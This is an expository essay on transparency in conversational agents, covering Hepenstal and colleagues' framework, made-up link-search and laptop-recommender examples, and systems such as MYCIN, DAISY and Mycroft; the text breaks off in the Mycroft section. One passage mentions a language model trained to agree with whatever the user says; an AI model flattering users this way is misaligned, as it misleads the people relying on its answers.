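# Transparency of conversational agents: explaining results and inspecting goals and constraints

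## What the two requirements ask of a conversational agent

A conversational agent is a computer system that people use by speaking or writing in ordinary language. Some are commercial assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Others serve one profession, such as police analysts who search crime records. Users ask questions in their own words and get answers without learning a query language, and they see no intermediate steps. This simplicity is most of the appeal, but it also means that users may not know how the system interpreted the question, which data it searched or where the search stopped.

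Transparency has many meanings in computing. In *Algorithmic transparency of conversational agents*, Hepenstal, Kodagoda and colleagues (2019) proposed a framework with two requirements: users should be able to explain the system's results, and they should be able to inspect and verify its goals and constraints. They argued that companies had built the generation of assistants that included Alexa, Siri and Google Home with neither requirement in mind. The assistants of 2025 and 2026 run on large language models and work quite differently, so it is an open question how much of this criticism still applies.

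### How conversational agents produce an answer

In the older design, the scripted agent, developers decide in advance which tasks the agent will handle and give each task a category label, called an intention. When a user types or speaks, the agent picks out names, dates and places, matches the whole sentence to an intention, runs the processes attached to that intention, and builds a reply from the results. Developers have to write new code to add a new kind of task. *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of LUIS, a Microsoft service for building chatbots. LUIS matches "book me a flight to London" to the intention for booking flights, and the agent then follows the rules for that task.

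A user whose request fits none of the intentions an agent recognizes can get a fluent reply to some other request. For example, a customer could tell Anna, the chatbot IKEA ran from 2005 to 2015, that they did not want to buy an item but wanted IKEA to pick it up, and receive a stock reply that IKEA did not offer store pick-up for online orders. The program had matched the customer's words to the wrong intention, and the reply did not show this.

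A language-model assistant has no such list of intentions. It relies on a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the preceding text. Developers train the network in two broad stages. First they adjust its numerical weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Then they train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, which makes the kind of reply they want more likely. Some developers also write a behaviour specification, which describes how the model should behave and which instructions take priority when, for example, a user's wishes conflict with those of the company running the service.

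When somebody uses the finished assistant, software around the model assembles a single long text. It usually opens with the system prompt, which is text that a company places before the conversation to instruct the model, and which the user normally does not see. The conversation follows. The model then generates its reply one token at a time, each drawn from the distribution

P(next token | system prompt, conversation, retrieved material, text generated so far).

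The retrieved material comes from search and other tools. If the model generates a search query in the right format, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues generating from there. Many current models also generate a reasoning trace, which is text written before the answer. Companies show users the trace in full, in summary or not at all. The user can therefore count on seeing only two of the things to the right of the bar, the conversation and the visible part of the reply. The weights, which determine the function P, do not appear anywhere in the text.

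How easily someone can find out why an agent gave a particular answer depends heavily on the agent's design. The developer of a scripted agent can look up which intention was triggered and read the code behind it. A language model computes every answer with the same network, and no part of that network is labelled "flight booking" or anything similar. Some hybrid agents translate the user's question directly into a database query. Hepenstal and colleagues considered this option for police work in 2021. They noted that it frees the analyst from a fixed list of intentions but offers no clear way to show how ambiguous everyday language was turned into exact query terms.

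### The definition and its setting

*What are you thinking?* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) restates the 2019 definition, in which transparency is the ease with which a user can explain the results a system gives and can also inspect and verify the system's goals and constraints within context. The 2019 paper concerned defence intelligence analysis, while the follow-up papers concerned criminal investigations. *Algorithmic opacity* (Paudyal and Wong, 2018) had already described the difficulties that opaque algorithms create for ethical decisions in criminal intelligence analysis.

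An analyst in this field searches police databases for people, vehicles, telephones and addresses, works out how they are connected, and advises commanders on which suspects and lines of inquiry to pursue. Hepenstal and colleagues point out that an analyst who misreads what a system did may send officers to the wrong place or fail to find a vulnerable victim. The analyst may also have to defend the methods and conclusions in court.

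The definition concerns how easily the user can explain, inspect and verify. This matters here because the user may have to tell a colleague or a judge what an answer rests on, and the software cannot testify in court. A system can print a long account of its own workings and still fall short if the person reading it cannot then give that explanation. The word "ease" also makes transparency a matter of degree that depends on the person. An analyst who works with network diagrams of crime records every week can readily understand one. A member of the public may learn nothing from the same diagram, in which case the system is, by this definition, less transparent to that person.

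The definition is part of what the group calls the Algorithmic Transparency Framework. Hepenstal's doctoral thesis, *Designing a Transparent Conversational System for Intelligence Analysis*, credits an earlier framework by Paudyal and colleagues from VALCRI, an EU-funded crime analysis project, and lists the concepts as explainability, interpretability and visibility, all within context. Explainability covers how the system arrived at a result, above all which data it used. Interpretability means that the user can understand the explanation, which accuracy alone does not ensure. Visibility means that the user can see which functions the system ran, what each was for and what its limits are. Context covers the task and the user, including the user's mental model, or existing picture, of how the system works.

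Hepenstal and colleagues emphasize visibility most. They write that explanations of results usually display the underlying data and its important features, and they argue that such a display is not enough for high-stakes work.

### "No link found"

In their standard example, an analyst asks a conversational agent whether there is a link between Person A and Person B, and the agent returns "No link found." The analyst cannot tell whether the system took "link" to mean a direct connection in the records or a chain of connections of any length.

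A small made-up database shows what can go wrong. It holds five records:

- A is the registered keeper of car X.
- Police once stopped B at the wheel of car X.
- A and C share an address.
- C telephoned D.
- Police arrested D and B together.

Each person or object is a node in a graph, and each record joins two nodes. The distance d(A, B) is the number of records in the shortest chain from A to B. Here d(A, B) = 2, by way of the car. A longer chain of three records goes through C and D. Suppose the agent reports a link exactly when d(A, B) ≤ k, where k is a limit that a developer chose. With k = 1, the agent searches only for direct links and returns "No link found" about two people who have used the same car.

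| Search rule | Reply about A and B | What the search leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links only | "No link found" | The car X, and the chain through C and D |
| One shortest path, up to three steps | A link through car X | The chain through C and D |
| Every path of up to three steps | Links through car X and through C and D | Any chain of four steps or more |

A rule that allows more steps gives a better answer in this case, but for any limit k, some pair of people may be k + 1 steps apart, and the agent will return "No link found" for them. An unlimited search would not be much use either, because almost everyone in a large police database is connected to almost everyone else by some route. A sensible system therefore has to limit its search, and the analyst has to know what the limit is.

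If the agent follows the first rule and the analyst asks it to explain its answer, it can show that it searched for a record naming both A and B and found none. The analyst can confirm this in the database. As an explanation from the data, this is true and complete, but it leaves the analyst believing that the two people are unconnected. Anyone would spot the car in a database of five records, but in one with millions the analyst can see only the empty result.

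There are reasons to treat the second requirement as separate from the first, although one could argue that a proper explanation of how the agent reached its answer would mention the limit, and a designer can print both in one message. Methods that explain a result by tracing it to data start from what the system used, whereas the limit concerns what the system never looked at, and no record in the database corresponds to it. The limit also applies to later questions, so an analyst who knows it can plan those questions around it, which an explanation of one past answer does not allow.

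A positive answer can mislead in the same way. When Hepenstal and colleagues asked Pan, their prototype agent for police analysts, "who is linked to IDMOB3?", it named the owner of that mobile phone, Susan Leech, and displayed the supporting records. Pan searched only for people who had taken a direct part in an activity involving the phone. A partner living with the owner would not have appeared, and nothing in the displayed records indicated this.

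Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, observed this mistake in an exercise with ten intelligence analysts. One analyst assumed that no path existed because the system had found no shortest path. Seconds later, the analyst read a description of the search and realised that it went only three steps out. All ten analysts could see the data behind the answers. Five could see only that data, and all five misunderstood how the system worked. The sample is very small, but all ten had at least three years' experience of this kind of analysis.

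An agent can also disclose its goal and constraints without explaining its results. For example, it might correctly state that it searches only for direct links, then report a link between A and car X without showing the underlying record. The analyst knows the goal and the constraint but still cannot explain the result, because without the record there is no way to tell whether A really keeps the car or a clerk mistyped a number plate.

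### Inspecting and verifying

The second requirement involves both inspecting and verifying goals and constraints. Inspecting a goal or constraint means seeing it, while verifying it means checking it, which can be done in two ways.

One check is whether the system interpreted the question as the user meant it. Hepenstal and colleagues say that verification includes confirming that the system matched the question to the correct intention and seeing what effect the constraints of its processes have. The customer who wrote to Anna could do neither. Better software reduces such mismatches but can't eliminate them, since, as Hepenstal and colleagues observe, two analysts may mean different things by "linked" and both be right. Only the user knows which meaning was intended, so the user has to compare it with the system's interpretation, which is possible only if the system shows that interpretation.

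The other check is whether the goals and constraints on display are the ones that govern the answer. Suppose the made-up agent is labelled "searches up to three steps", but last month a developer cut the limit to two to speed up the system and forgot to update the label. The analyst reads the label, finds that three steps is exactly what the question needs, and accepts a "No link found" about two people who are three steps apart. Inspection and the first check both went smoothly even though the label was false.

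The remedy is fairly simple for a scripted agent. A tester adds pairs of fictitious people to the database at distances of one, two, three and four steps, asks about each pair, and sees where the agent stops reporting links. In Pan the gap is narrow to begin with, because each description on the screen belongs to a specific module of code. Perhaps for that reason, the papers discuss the first check much more than the second, though Hepenstal and colleagues warn that trust without verification can open the way to deception by an algorithm. They also point out that an agent that learns from its users may handle the same question differently from one day to the next. A check of such an agent may therefore be a poor guide to its later answers.

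Few users will ever plant fictitious people in a database, which is awkward for the definition. In practice an auditor or a technical department would do it and publish the outcome. Read strictly, the definition requires users to verify for themselves, so this would not count. It seems more sensible to count it as partial support, though the user must then be able to judge the auditor as well.

### What counts as a goal or a constraint in a language-model assistant

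The definition dates from a time when a designer could list an agent's functions and describe each in a sentence. Applying it to a language-model assistant extends what Hepenstal and colleagues proposed, and others might reasonably apply it differently. At least five things in such an assistant could be called a "goal" or "constraint".

The limits of search and tools are the closest match to the original sense. Suppose a journalist asks an assistant whether two companies have any ties. The assistant runs two web searches, and the software passes the first ten results to the model. None of them mentions both companies, so the assistant replies that it found no connection. A company register behind a login would have shown that one person sits on both boards. This is like the case of car X, except that the limit is ten search results instead of one step in a graph.

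A system prompt fits almost as well. The company can use it to set a goal ("recommend our own products where suitable") or a constraint ("do not give legal advice"). It is ordinary text, so a user who gets hold of it can read it.

Users can also read behaviour specifications where developers publish them, but these are less directly connected to the answer. A specification records what the developer intended, while training produces tendencies in the weights that may match the specification closely, loosely or in some respects not at all. For instance, a model might have learned to agree with whatever opinion the user has just voiced because the people who rated its answers during training liked being agreed with. This tendency might not be documented anywhere. It probably counts as a goal under this definition, though one may doubt that a statistical tendency deserves the name, because it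 steers answers much as a written instruction would and a user who knew of it would read the answers differently.

Commercial aims are the most disputable item. A company may want longer conversations, more subscriptions or advertising income. Nearly every product has such a motive, so listing them all as the system's goals would make the term meaningless. A workable test is whether the aim changes what the assistant generates. If a retailer pays for placement and its products move up the list of recommendations, the aim has become one of the system's goals in the sense that matters to the user, whether it influenced the output through the system prompt, training or search ranking.

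A user of these assistants can often tell from the reply whether the assistant understood the question, and can ask a follow-up if it did not, which is an improvement on Anna. Limits on search are harder to notice, as the journalist's case shows. It is harder still to check whether the stated goals are the ones the assistant acts on. Users can inspect a published system prompt, but they cannot tell from it whether that version is still in use or whether the model follows it. A behaviour specification describes what training is meant to produce, and the training may not produce it. The planted pairs that expose a false label in a scripted agent test one function with one numerical limit, but a language model accepts any text, so testers can only sample its behaviour. Asking the assistant which goals it follows does not settle the matter, because that reply comes from the same weights and system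 prompt as the answer in doubt.

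## How other definitions of transparency compare

Researchers who work on robots, recommender systems and machine learning have each defined transparency for their own purposes. Clinciu and Hastie (2019) observed in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* that even within explainable AI, authors seemed to use terms interchangeably, and that this was causing confusion. Two companies can therefore both call their assistants transparent while giving users quite different information. Comparing the definitions can show what information a designer would have to provide under each one, but experiments and audits are needed to find out whether people make better decisions with that information, or whether any product on sale provides it.

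### A laptop adviser with a hidden preference

A made-up shopping assistant can serve as a common test. A customer asks it for a 14-inch laptop with 16 GB of memory for about £800. The assistant drops every laptop with the wrong screen or too little memory, gives each remaining laptop i the score

s(i) = v(i) − b · m(i),

and recommends the laptop with the lowest score. Here v(i) is the fraction by which the price exceeds the budget (0 if it does not), m(i) is 1 if a seller called Marlow offers the laptop and 0 otherwise, and b is a bonus that Marlow has paid for.

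Two laptops remain. Laptop P, from another seller, costs £800, so its score is 0. Marlow's laptop Q costs £880, 10% over budget, and with b = 0.15 its score is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. The assistant recommends Q and explains that it has the screen and memory the customer asked for, at a price close to the budget. This is true, but the customer does not learn that P met the same needs for £80 less, or that Marlow paid.

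### Explaining a choice and explaining a system

In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Gilpin, Bau and colleagues wrote that an explanation should be both interpretable and complete. It is interpretable if it describes a system's internals in a way people can understand, and complete if it describes the system's operation accurately. An explanation is more complete if it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The two aims conflict because the most complete description of a neural network is the full list of its operations and parameters, which nobody can follow.

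The explanation of Q is easy to understand but not very complete. A customer who relied on it would expect the assistant to pick the cheapest laptop that meets the stated needs, and would be wrong whenever Marlow's price was only a little higher. The omission is therefore a defect under this definition. However, the definition does not distinguish goals from other facts about how the system operates, so the bonus has the same status as the rule for rounding prices. Gilpin and colleagues did regard some omissions as worse than others, and warned that it is unethical to shape an explanation to hide a system's undesirable attributes.

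In *What Did I Say Again?*, Schott, Hienert and Papenmeier (2024) review several finer distinctions that recommender researchers draw. Tintarev listed seven aims that an explanation may serve. In her list, transparency means explaining how the system works, while scrutability means allowing users to tell the system that it is wrong. The list also includes persuasiveness (convincing people to try or buy something), an aim that the explanation of Q serves quite well.

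Scrutability resembles one part of verifying, which is checking that the system understood the question as the user meant it. If £800 was a customer's firm limit, the customer could say so and the assistant would drop Q. But the customer cannot object to a bonus they don't know about, so an assistant can let users correct it on every need they state and still favour Marlow.

Vig and colleagues distinguished justification, which gives a reason why an item suits the user, from transparency, which describes how the recommendation mechanism works. "You liked other films by this director" is a justification. Everything the laptop assistant told its customer about Q was also justification. An honest description of the mechanism would have to include the scoring rule.

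Vorm and Miller's account is the most detailed of these. They divided transparency in recommender systems into five factors:

- The qualities of the data, which here would include where the prices came from.
- The options known to the system, which would put P on the screen next to Q.
- The representation of the user, such as a stored budget of £800.
- Social influence, meaning how the system groups the user with other people.
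- System parameters and logic, which take in the system's reasoning, policies and limitations.

The last factor covers the bonus directly. Showing the options would also help, because a customer who saw both laptops might well ask why the more expensive one came first.

### Goals and constraints on display

Military research on robots gives goals a more prominent place, because an operator who supervises a machine needs to know what it is about to do. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, defined transparency as a quality of the interface: how well it lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. They drew on earlier work by Lee and See, who tied trust in automation to its purpose, process and performance, and on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a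 situation, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Their own model has three levels of information:

1. The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
2. The reasoning behind those actions, and the constraints the agent takes into account when planning them.
3. What the agent predicts will follow, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are.

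For the laptop assistant, level 1 would include the goal of finding a suitable laptop and the proposal of Q. Level 2 would include the filters and the scoring rule, and level 3 perhaps an estimate of how well Q will handle the customer's work. The model divides the material differently from the 2019 definition, placing goals at level 1 and constraints at level 2 with the reasoning that explains a result.

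Designers could show Marlow's bonus at level 1 or level 2, depending on whether they think of it as a goal or as a factor in the ranking. The choice matters because Chen and colleagues say an operator does not always need every level. In their example, an operator short of time may decide well enough from the proposed action and the projected outcome. A shopping assistant built on that pattern would recommend Q, predict that the customer will be happy with it, and omit the scoring rule.

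*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper on the model, gives an example of why such an omission matters. An agent reports that it based its plan on constraints x, y and z. The operator knows from intelligence reports the agent lacks that z does not matter, and tells the agent to ignore it. Without the agent's report, the operator might never have realised that the plan could be better. A customer who could see the bonus could likewise ask for a ranking that ignores it.

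Chen and colleagues also do not expect trust to rise with transparency. A display succeeds if it helps an operator understand that an agent is unreliable and therefore trust it less. By that standard, a disclosure that reduces Marlow's sales may be working properly.

Radlinski and Craswell introduced a narrower idea, system revealment, in research on conversational search. It means revealing the system's capabilities and its corpus, the collection it searches. This would reveal that an assistant searched only Marlow's stock, but not that an assistant searching everybody's stock gave Marlow a bonus. Schott, Hienert and Lattenkamp (2026), in *Cleo*, extended the term to include the system's internal decision-making, which would cover the bonus. Their laptop adviser lets users open the scores behind a ranking.

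### Transparency as good communication

All these definitions concern what a system should disclose. In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) focus instead on what the listener ends up believing. They adopt Lyons's definition of transparency as accurate perceptions of a robot's ability, intent and situational constraints, and they consider communication transparent if it makes these perceptions as accurate as possible. To achieve this, they rely on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, under which speakers should say only what they have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear.

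Full disclosure can therefore make a system less transparent. A customer who received the whole scoring program might understand the system less well than one who read a sentence that explains the result and discloses the goal, such as "Marlow pays us, which is why its laptop ranks above one that costs £80 less."

Grice's maxims describe only speakers who want to help. Scheutz and colleagues point out that a robot can admit mistakes without embarrassment because it has no social standing to protect, but they concede that the company behind it may want to avoid looking bad. They also accept that transparency can backfire outside cooperative settings. For example, if a robot tells a stranger whom it trusts, the stranger can more easily impersonate that person. A shop could similarly defend keeping its ranking formula secret, since sellers who knew it would tune their listings to it. That is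 a fair reason to withhold the exact value of b, but it hardly justifies concealing that Marlow paid.

The table compares the definitions on the laptop case. "Verifying" here means that the user has some way to check what the system shows.

| Definition | Explaining the result | Inspecting goals and constraints | Verifying them | Would it expose the bonus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepenstal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
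| Gilpin and colleagues | Yes | As part of a complete account | No | Only if the account covers the scoring rule |
| Tintarev: transparency | Yes | Not separately | No | Only if "how it works" covers ranking |
| Tintarev: scrutability | No | No | In part, by correcting misreadings | No |
| Vig and colleagues: justification | In part | No | No | No |
| Vorm and Miller | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, level 2 | Yes, levels 1 and 2 | No | Only if the designer shows the right level |
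| Radlinski and Craswell | No | Capabilities and corpus | No | No |
| Scheutz and colleagues | Yes | Where relevant to the listener | No | Yes, if the company cooperates |

The verifying column is almost empty because only the 2019 definition requires that users be able to check the account they are given. Several others require an accurate account, and Scheutz and colleagues insist on truthfulness, but these duties fall on whoever designs the system or speaks for it. If an otherwise excellent display left out Marlow's bonus, a customer relying on any of the other definitions would have no way to find out.

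### Whether the two requirements are distinct

The 2019 definition treats explaining results and disclosing goals as separate requirements, so a system could presumably meet one without the other. The laptop adviser that Schott and colleagues built in 2024 comes close to explaining its results without disclosing how it chooses. It covers 3,638 laptop descriptions from Amazon. It asks about purpose, price, screen size, storage, memory and battery life, converts vague replies such as "not too big" into ranges of values, and filters the catalogue after each reply. The fullest version shows users their own words, what the assistant searched for as a result, and the matching feature of the recommended laptop. For example, a user who wanted a small machine to carry around at work would see that the assistant searched for 15 inches or less.

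A user of this adviser can explain how the laptop fits the request and can see the limit applied to each feature. But if several laptops fit, the adviser presents the one with the highest average customer rating, and its explanations cover only the user's stated needs. Choosing by rating is fairly harmless, but a designer could make the adviser choose by Marlow's bonus instead without changing the wording of any explanation.

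In the opposite case, the assistant's goals can be inspected but its results are not explained, as when the link to car X is reported without its record. Suppose the shop publishes the scoring rule, an auditor confirms it, and the assistant shows that it understood the request. The assistant then recommends a laptop by name, without giving its price, its seller or any alternatives. The customer knows about the bonus but cannot tell whether this laptop won because it was cheap or because it was Marlow's.

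One may object that the first case is just a bad explanation. An answer to "Why Q and not P?" has to mention the bonus, because without it P would have won. Schott and colleagues' adviser also doesn't explain why it chose one suitable laptop over another. On this view, a complete explanation of the result already includes the goals, so a separate requirement to disclose them is redundant.

The objection is right about Q at £880. Now swap the prices, so that Q costs £800 and P costs £880. Q scores −0.15 and P scores 0.10, but Q would have won with no bonus at all. The assistant can explain this choice fully, alternatives included, without mentioning Marlow's payment, because the payment made no difference. It will make a difference to some later customer. The bonus reverses the order of the two laptops exactly when

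0 < v(Q) − v(P) < b,

that is, when Marlow's laptop is the worse match by less than b. Even a customer who catches the bonus at work, as in the original example, learns only that b is greater than 0.10. Nothing in that one choice indicates whether Marlow could charge 15% over budget and still come first, or 50%.

A defender of the objection can ask for an explanation that covers more than one choice. If a complete explanation must let people anticipate what the system will do in any situation, as Gilpin and colleagues' notion of completeness suggests, then it must contain b, and a separate list of goals would add nothing. Conversely, in a system this simple, a customer with the whole rule and catalogue could calculate every recommendation and so explain it. But real users do not get such complete accounts and could not read them. Designers have to leave things out, and those who include only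 what mattered to the present answer will omit goals and constraints that did not matter this time.

In a demonstration by Scheutz and colleagues, a person told a robot to walk backward, and it refused, explaining that it had no rear sensors. It gave only this reason because its designers, following Grice, had it state the most important one. When the person assured it that the area behind it was safe, the robot refused again, because it accepts facts it cannot check only from people it trusts, and it did not trust this person. The first explanation was adequate for the first refusal, but it left out the trust constraint, so the person tried a remedy that could not work.

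The objection therefore holds for inspection in principle, though not for any explanation short enough to use. It doesn't hold for verification at all, because an account of any length can leave out the bonus and still look honest, just as the out-of-date label on the crime database can. The outside check here would be an auditor's test using two laptops that are identical except for who sells them.

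## Systems built to explain themselves

Programmers have built systems that report their own reasoning since the 1970s. A working system, unlike a definition, shows that designers can meet a requirement under at least one set of conditions. MYCIN, DAISY and a modified version of the voice assistant Mycroft each let users inspect a different part of the process, but none fully satisfies both requirements.

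### MYCIN's goals and rules

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on identifying and treating serious infections. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules supplied by experts. According to one rule, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), there is strongly suggestive evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

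MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could conclude something about identity. When a rule depended on a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and MYCIN tried the rules for it or asked the physician. At any moment it had a stack of unfinished goals, each linked to the one above by the rule that had created it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how MYCIN also kept a "history tree" of the consultation, with a node for each goal and a note of which rules had succeeded, which had failed and why.

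When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY or HOW instead of answering. WHY moved up the stack of goals, and HOW looked up the record of a goal already reached. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the physician typed WHY. The program printed the next goal up, which was to determine the organism's category, and the rule linking the question to that goal. It listed the parts of the rule it had already established (the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) and the part still missing. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, the rule gave 0.8 evidence for one family of bacteria.

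A second WHY moved up another level and showed that MYCIN needed the category to identify the organism. The physician then typed HOW about the oxygen finding, and the program named the rule behind it. When the physician typed HOW about the gram stain, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

Because WHY can mean several things, MYCIN first printed how it had interpreted the question, for example as asking why it was important to determine the organism's category. The physician could then spot a misunderstanding immediately, which is one of the two checks that make up verification.

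The feature began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Edward Shortliffe, who led MYCIN's development, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. His colleagues saw that showing the same rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's question to a physician. MYCIN generated the English from templates for the components of its rules, so changing a rule automatically changed its explanation. This is safer than the label on the crime database, which a developer had to remember to update. Explanations of the interpreter, the part that decided which rules to try, did not update automatically, because programmers had written their own knowledge of it into the explanation routines. If someone had changed only the interpreter, those routines would have continued to describe the old one.

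Physicians could also ask why MYCIN had ruled something out. The program would look for rules that could have supported the rejected conclusion and report why they had failed. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) points out that such questions are generally difficult, because most systems recorded only the rules that had fired and because a conclusion can fail for an indefinite number of reasons. MYCIN did record failed rules, but it could not report on rules that nobody had written. Like "No link found," an organism's absence from the diagnosis would have been uninformative if the experts had never covered that organism.

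### The missing reasons

When Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he was surprised at how little MYCIN's explanations helped them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he writes that these explanations were "entirely in terms of its rules and goals". His main example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and can permanently blacken the teeth. Because the rule didn't include this reason, MYCIN could report applying the rule but couldn't justify it.

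Clancey's report *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* observes that experts can break a rule in difficult cases because they can reason about its justification. A doctor who knows that the rule against a drug is meant to prevent damage to the teeth might accept that damage to cure a dangerous infection if no other drug would work. Knowing only the rule would give the doctor no basis for making that choice.

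MYCIN also could not explain much of its questioning strategy. A rule might check that a patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, simply so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule showed that the age condition was there to avoid a pointless question, while the alcoholism condition was evidence. MYCIN tried the rules for any one goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, and this was often the real reason it asked one question before another.

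Adding the reasons was difficult. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, and that a causal explanation has no natural stopping point. The tetracycline explanation, for example, soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. Ten years after the original article, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) also lowered his expectations of such justifications. He regarded them as after-the-fact accounts of a design, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

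Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, made a similar criticism and built a system to address it. He compared existing expert systems to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. In informal trials in 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. When one asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. A program that only translated its code into English could not have given this answer.

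XPLAIN captured such reasons by having a second program write the adviser. This automatic programmer broke abstract goals down into working code, using a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model contained medical facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. The domain principles contained methods, such as lowering the dose for a patient with a condition that increases sensitivity to the drug. The automatic programmer combined the two into code that checked the patient's potassium, and recorded how it had done so. When a physician asked why the adviser needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could answer from that record. One participant, however, did not know whether "stable" kidney function meant normal function or function that was abnormal but not changing, and Swartout acknowledged that XPLAIN could not clear up this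 kind of confusion.

Hepenstal and colleagues later set separate requirements for explaining results and for inspecting goals and constraints, a division that neither Swartout nor Clancey made. Swartout separated describing what a program did from justifying it, but both would count as explaining a result. He came closer to the second requirement when he wrote that explanations can help users discover when a system is working beyond its expertise, as did Clancey with his interest in the order in which a program pursues its goals. Neither requirement clearly covers the need to know why a constraint exists. A physician could read the tetracycline rule, which constrains what MYCIN will recommend, and confirm that it was in force without learning its purpose. Hepenstal and colleagues want users to verify constraints "within context", which arguably includes judging whether a constraint suits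 the patient in question. To do that, users would also need to know the reason for the constraint.

### DAISY and the five principles

By the 2020s most research on conversational agents used neural networks. Wahde and Virgolin (2021), in *The five Is*, argued for a return to designs that people can read, and proposed five principles:

- Interpretability: developers build the agent from operations that people can understand, such as searching and sorting.
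- Inherent capability to explain: the agent can describe those operations to any user.
- Independent data: developers can replace the agent's facts without changing its conversational abilities.
- Interactive learning: a person teaches the agent in ordinary language.
- Inquisitiveness: the agent proposes ways to generalize what it has learned, and a person accepts or rejects them.

Wahde and Virgolin's dialogue manager, described in detail in *DAISY* (2022), follows all five. It matches a user's words to a stored pattern, which triggers a sequence of "cognitive actions". To find the largest city in France, DAISY retrieves all cities, keeps those in France, sorts them by population, largest first, then takes the first and extracts its name. Each action has a short description with blanks for details such as "city" or "France". As DAISY runs the actions, it fills in the blanks, joins the descriptions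 with words like "then" and "finally", and stores the resulting explanation in case the user asks for it.

An error in the 2021 paper shows how useful these explanations can be. To find the second-largest city in France, the example sorts cities in ascending order of population and takes the second one, which would be the second smallest. The sample explanation includes the words "ascending order", so a careful reader can find the error without seeing any code.

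An agent of this type would also do better on the question about Persons A and B, because the account of its steps would show whether it had searched only for direct links. The account would not reveal gaps in the data, however. If someone had loaded only three French cities into DAISY, it would accurately report retrieving all the French cities in its data, and the user could still get the wrong answer.

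Wahde and Virgolin compared DAISY with two neural systems on two public collections of dialogues. KVR contains requests that a driver might make about navigation, appointments and the weather, and MWOZ contains requests about hotels, restaurants and places of interest. DF-Net was a specialized network that its developers had trained on both collections. GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020, received two worked examples with each request. The tests measured whether answers contained the right facts:

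precision = correct facts given / all facts given

recall = correct facts given / all facts required

Wahde and Virgolin taught DAISY one request in each of the six categories. Their main test used 45 requests per collection, all variations on those DAISY had learned. They also ran DAISY and DF-Net on the original collections, although DAISY handled only the first exchange of each dialogue. The table gives precision and recall in per cent.

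| Test | DAISY | DF-Net | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVR, variations on taught requests | 100 / 81.5 | 51.6 / 60.7 | 85.3 / 73.3 |
| MWOZ, variations on taught requests | 100 / 75.0 | 37.3 / 41.7 | 97.2 / 85.8 |
| KVR, original | 92.3 / 32.1 | 68.3 / 57.6 | Not tested |
| MWOZ, original | 86.5 / 20.5 | 29.6 / 42.2 | Not tested |

DAISY rarely gave a wrong fact, but on the original KVR requests it left out about two thirds of the facts required. Its perfect precision in the first two rows means little because, as Wahde and Virgolin note, it could not have retrieved a false fact on those tests. The last row contains an error. The paper gives 20.5 for both recall and F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). But a precision of 86.5 and a recall of 20.5 would produce an F1 of about 33. If 20.5 is the F1 score, recall was closer to 12. Either way, DAISY missed most of the required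 facts, which is unsurprising because it had learned one kind of request per category.

The tests also required a compromise on transparency, because DAISY's own patterns could not handle different wordings. Wahde and Virgolin added a neural network that matched each request to the most similar one DAISY had learned. When one user wanted an Indian restaurant in the north of the city, the network matched this to a request for information about a named restaurant and treated the word "restaurant" as a reference to Restaurant Alimentum. DAISY then returned details of a moderately priced place serving modern European food. Anna made the same kind of mistake. Unlike Anna's customers, the user could ask DAISY for its steps and notice the odd choice of restaurant, but nobody could tell from the network why it had made that match. With exact matching, DAISY replied that it did not understand.

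DAISY meets the first requirement very well for the tasks it can handle. How well it reveals goals and constraints depends on how its developers describe its actions. If the laptop adviser ran on DAISY, a step described as "sorted by price and by payment from the seller" would reveal Marlow's bonus, while "sorted by score" would hide it. An auditor could check each description against its code fairly easily, since the experiments needed only 15 actions. Wahde and Virgolin have not studied how users respond to the explanations.

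### An audit trail for Mycroft

A spoken request to a voice assistant may send personal data to companies the user has never heard of. In *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?*, Huynh, Seymour and colleagues (2023) modified Mycroft, an open-source voice assistant, to record these transfers. They added code where Mycroft interprets a request and where one of its skills, or apps, contacts an outside service.

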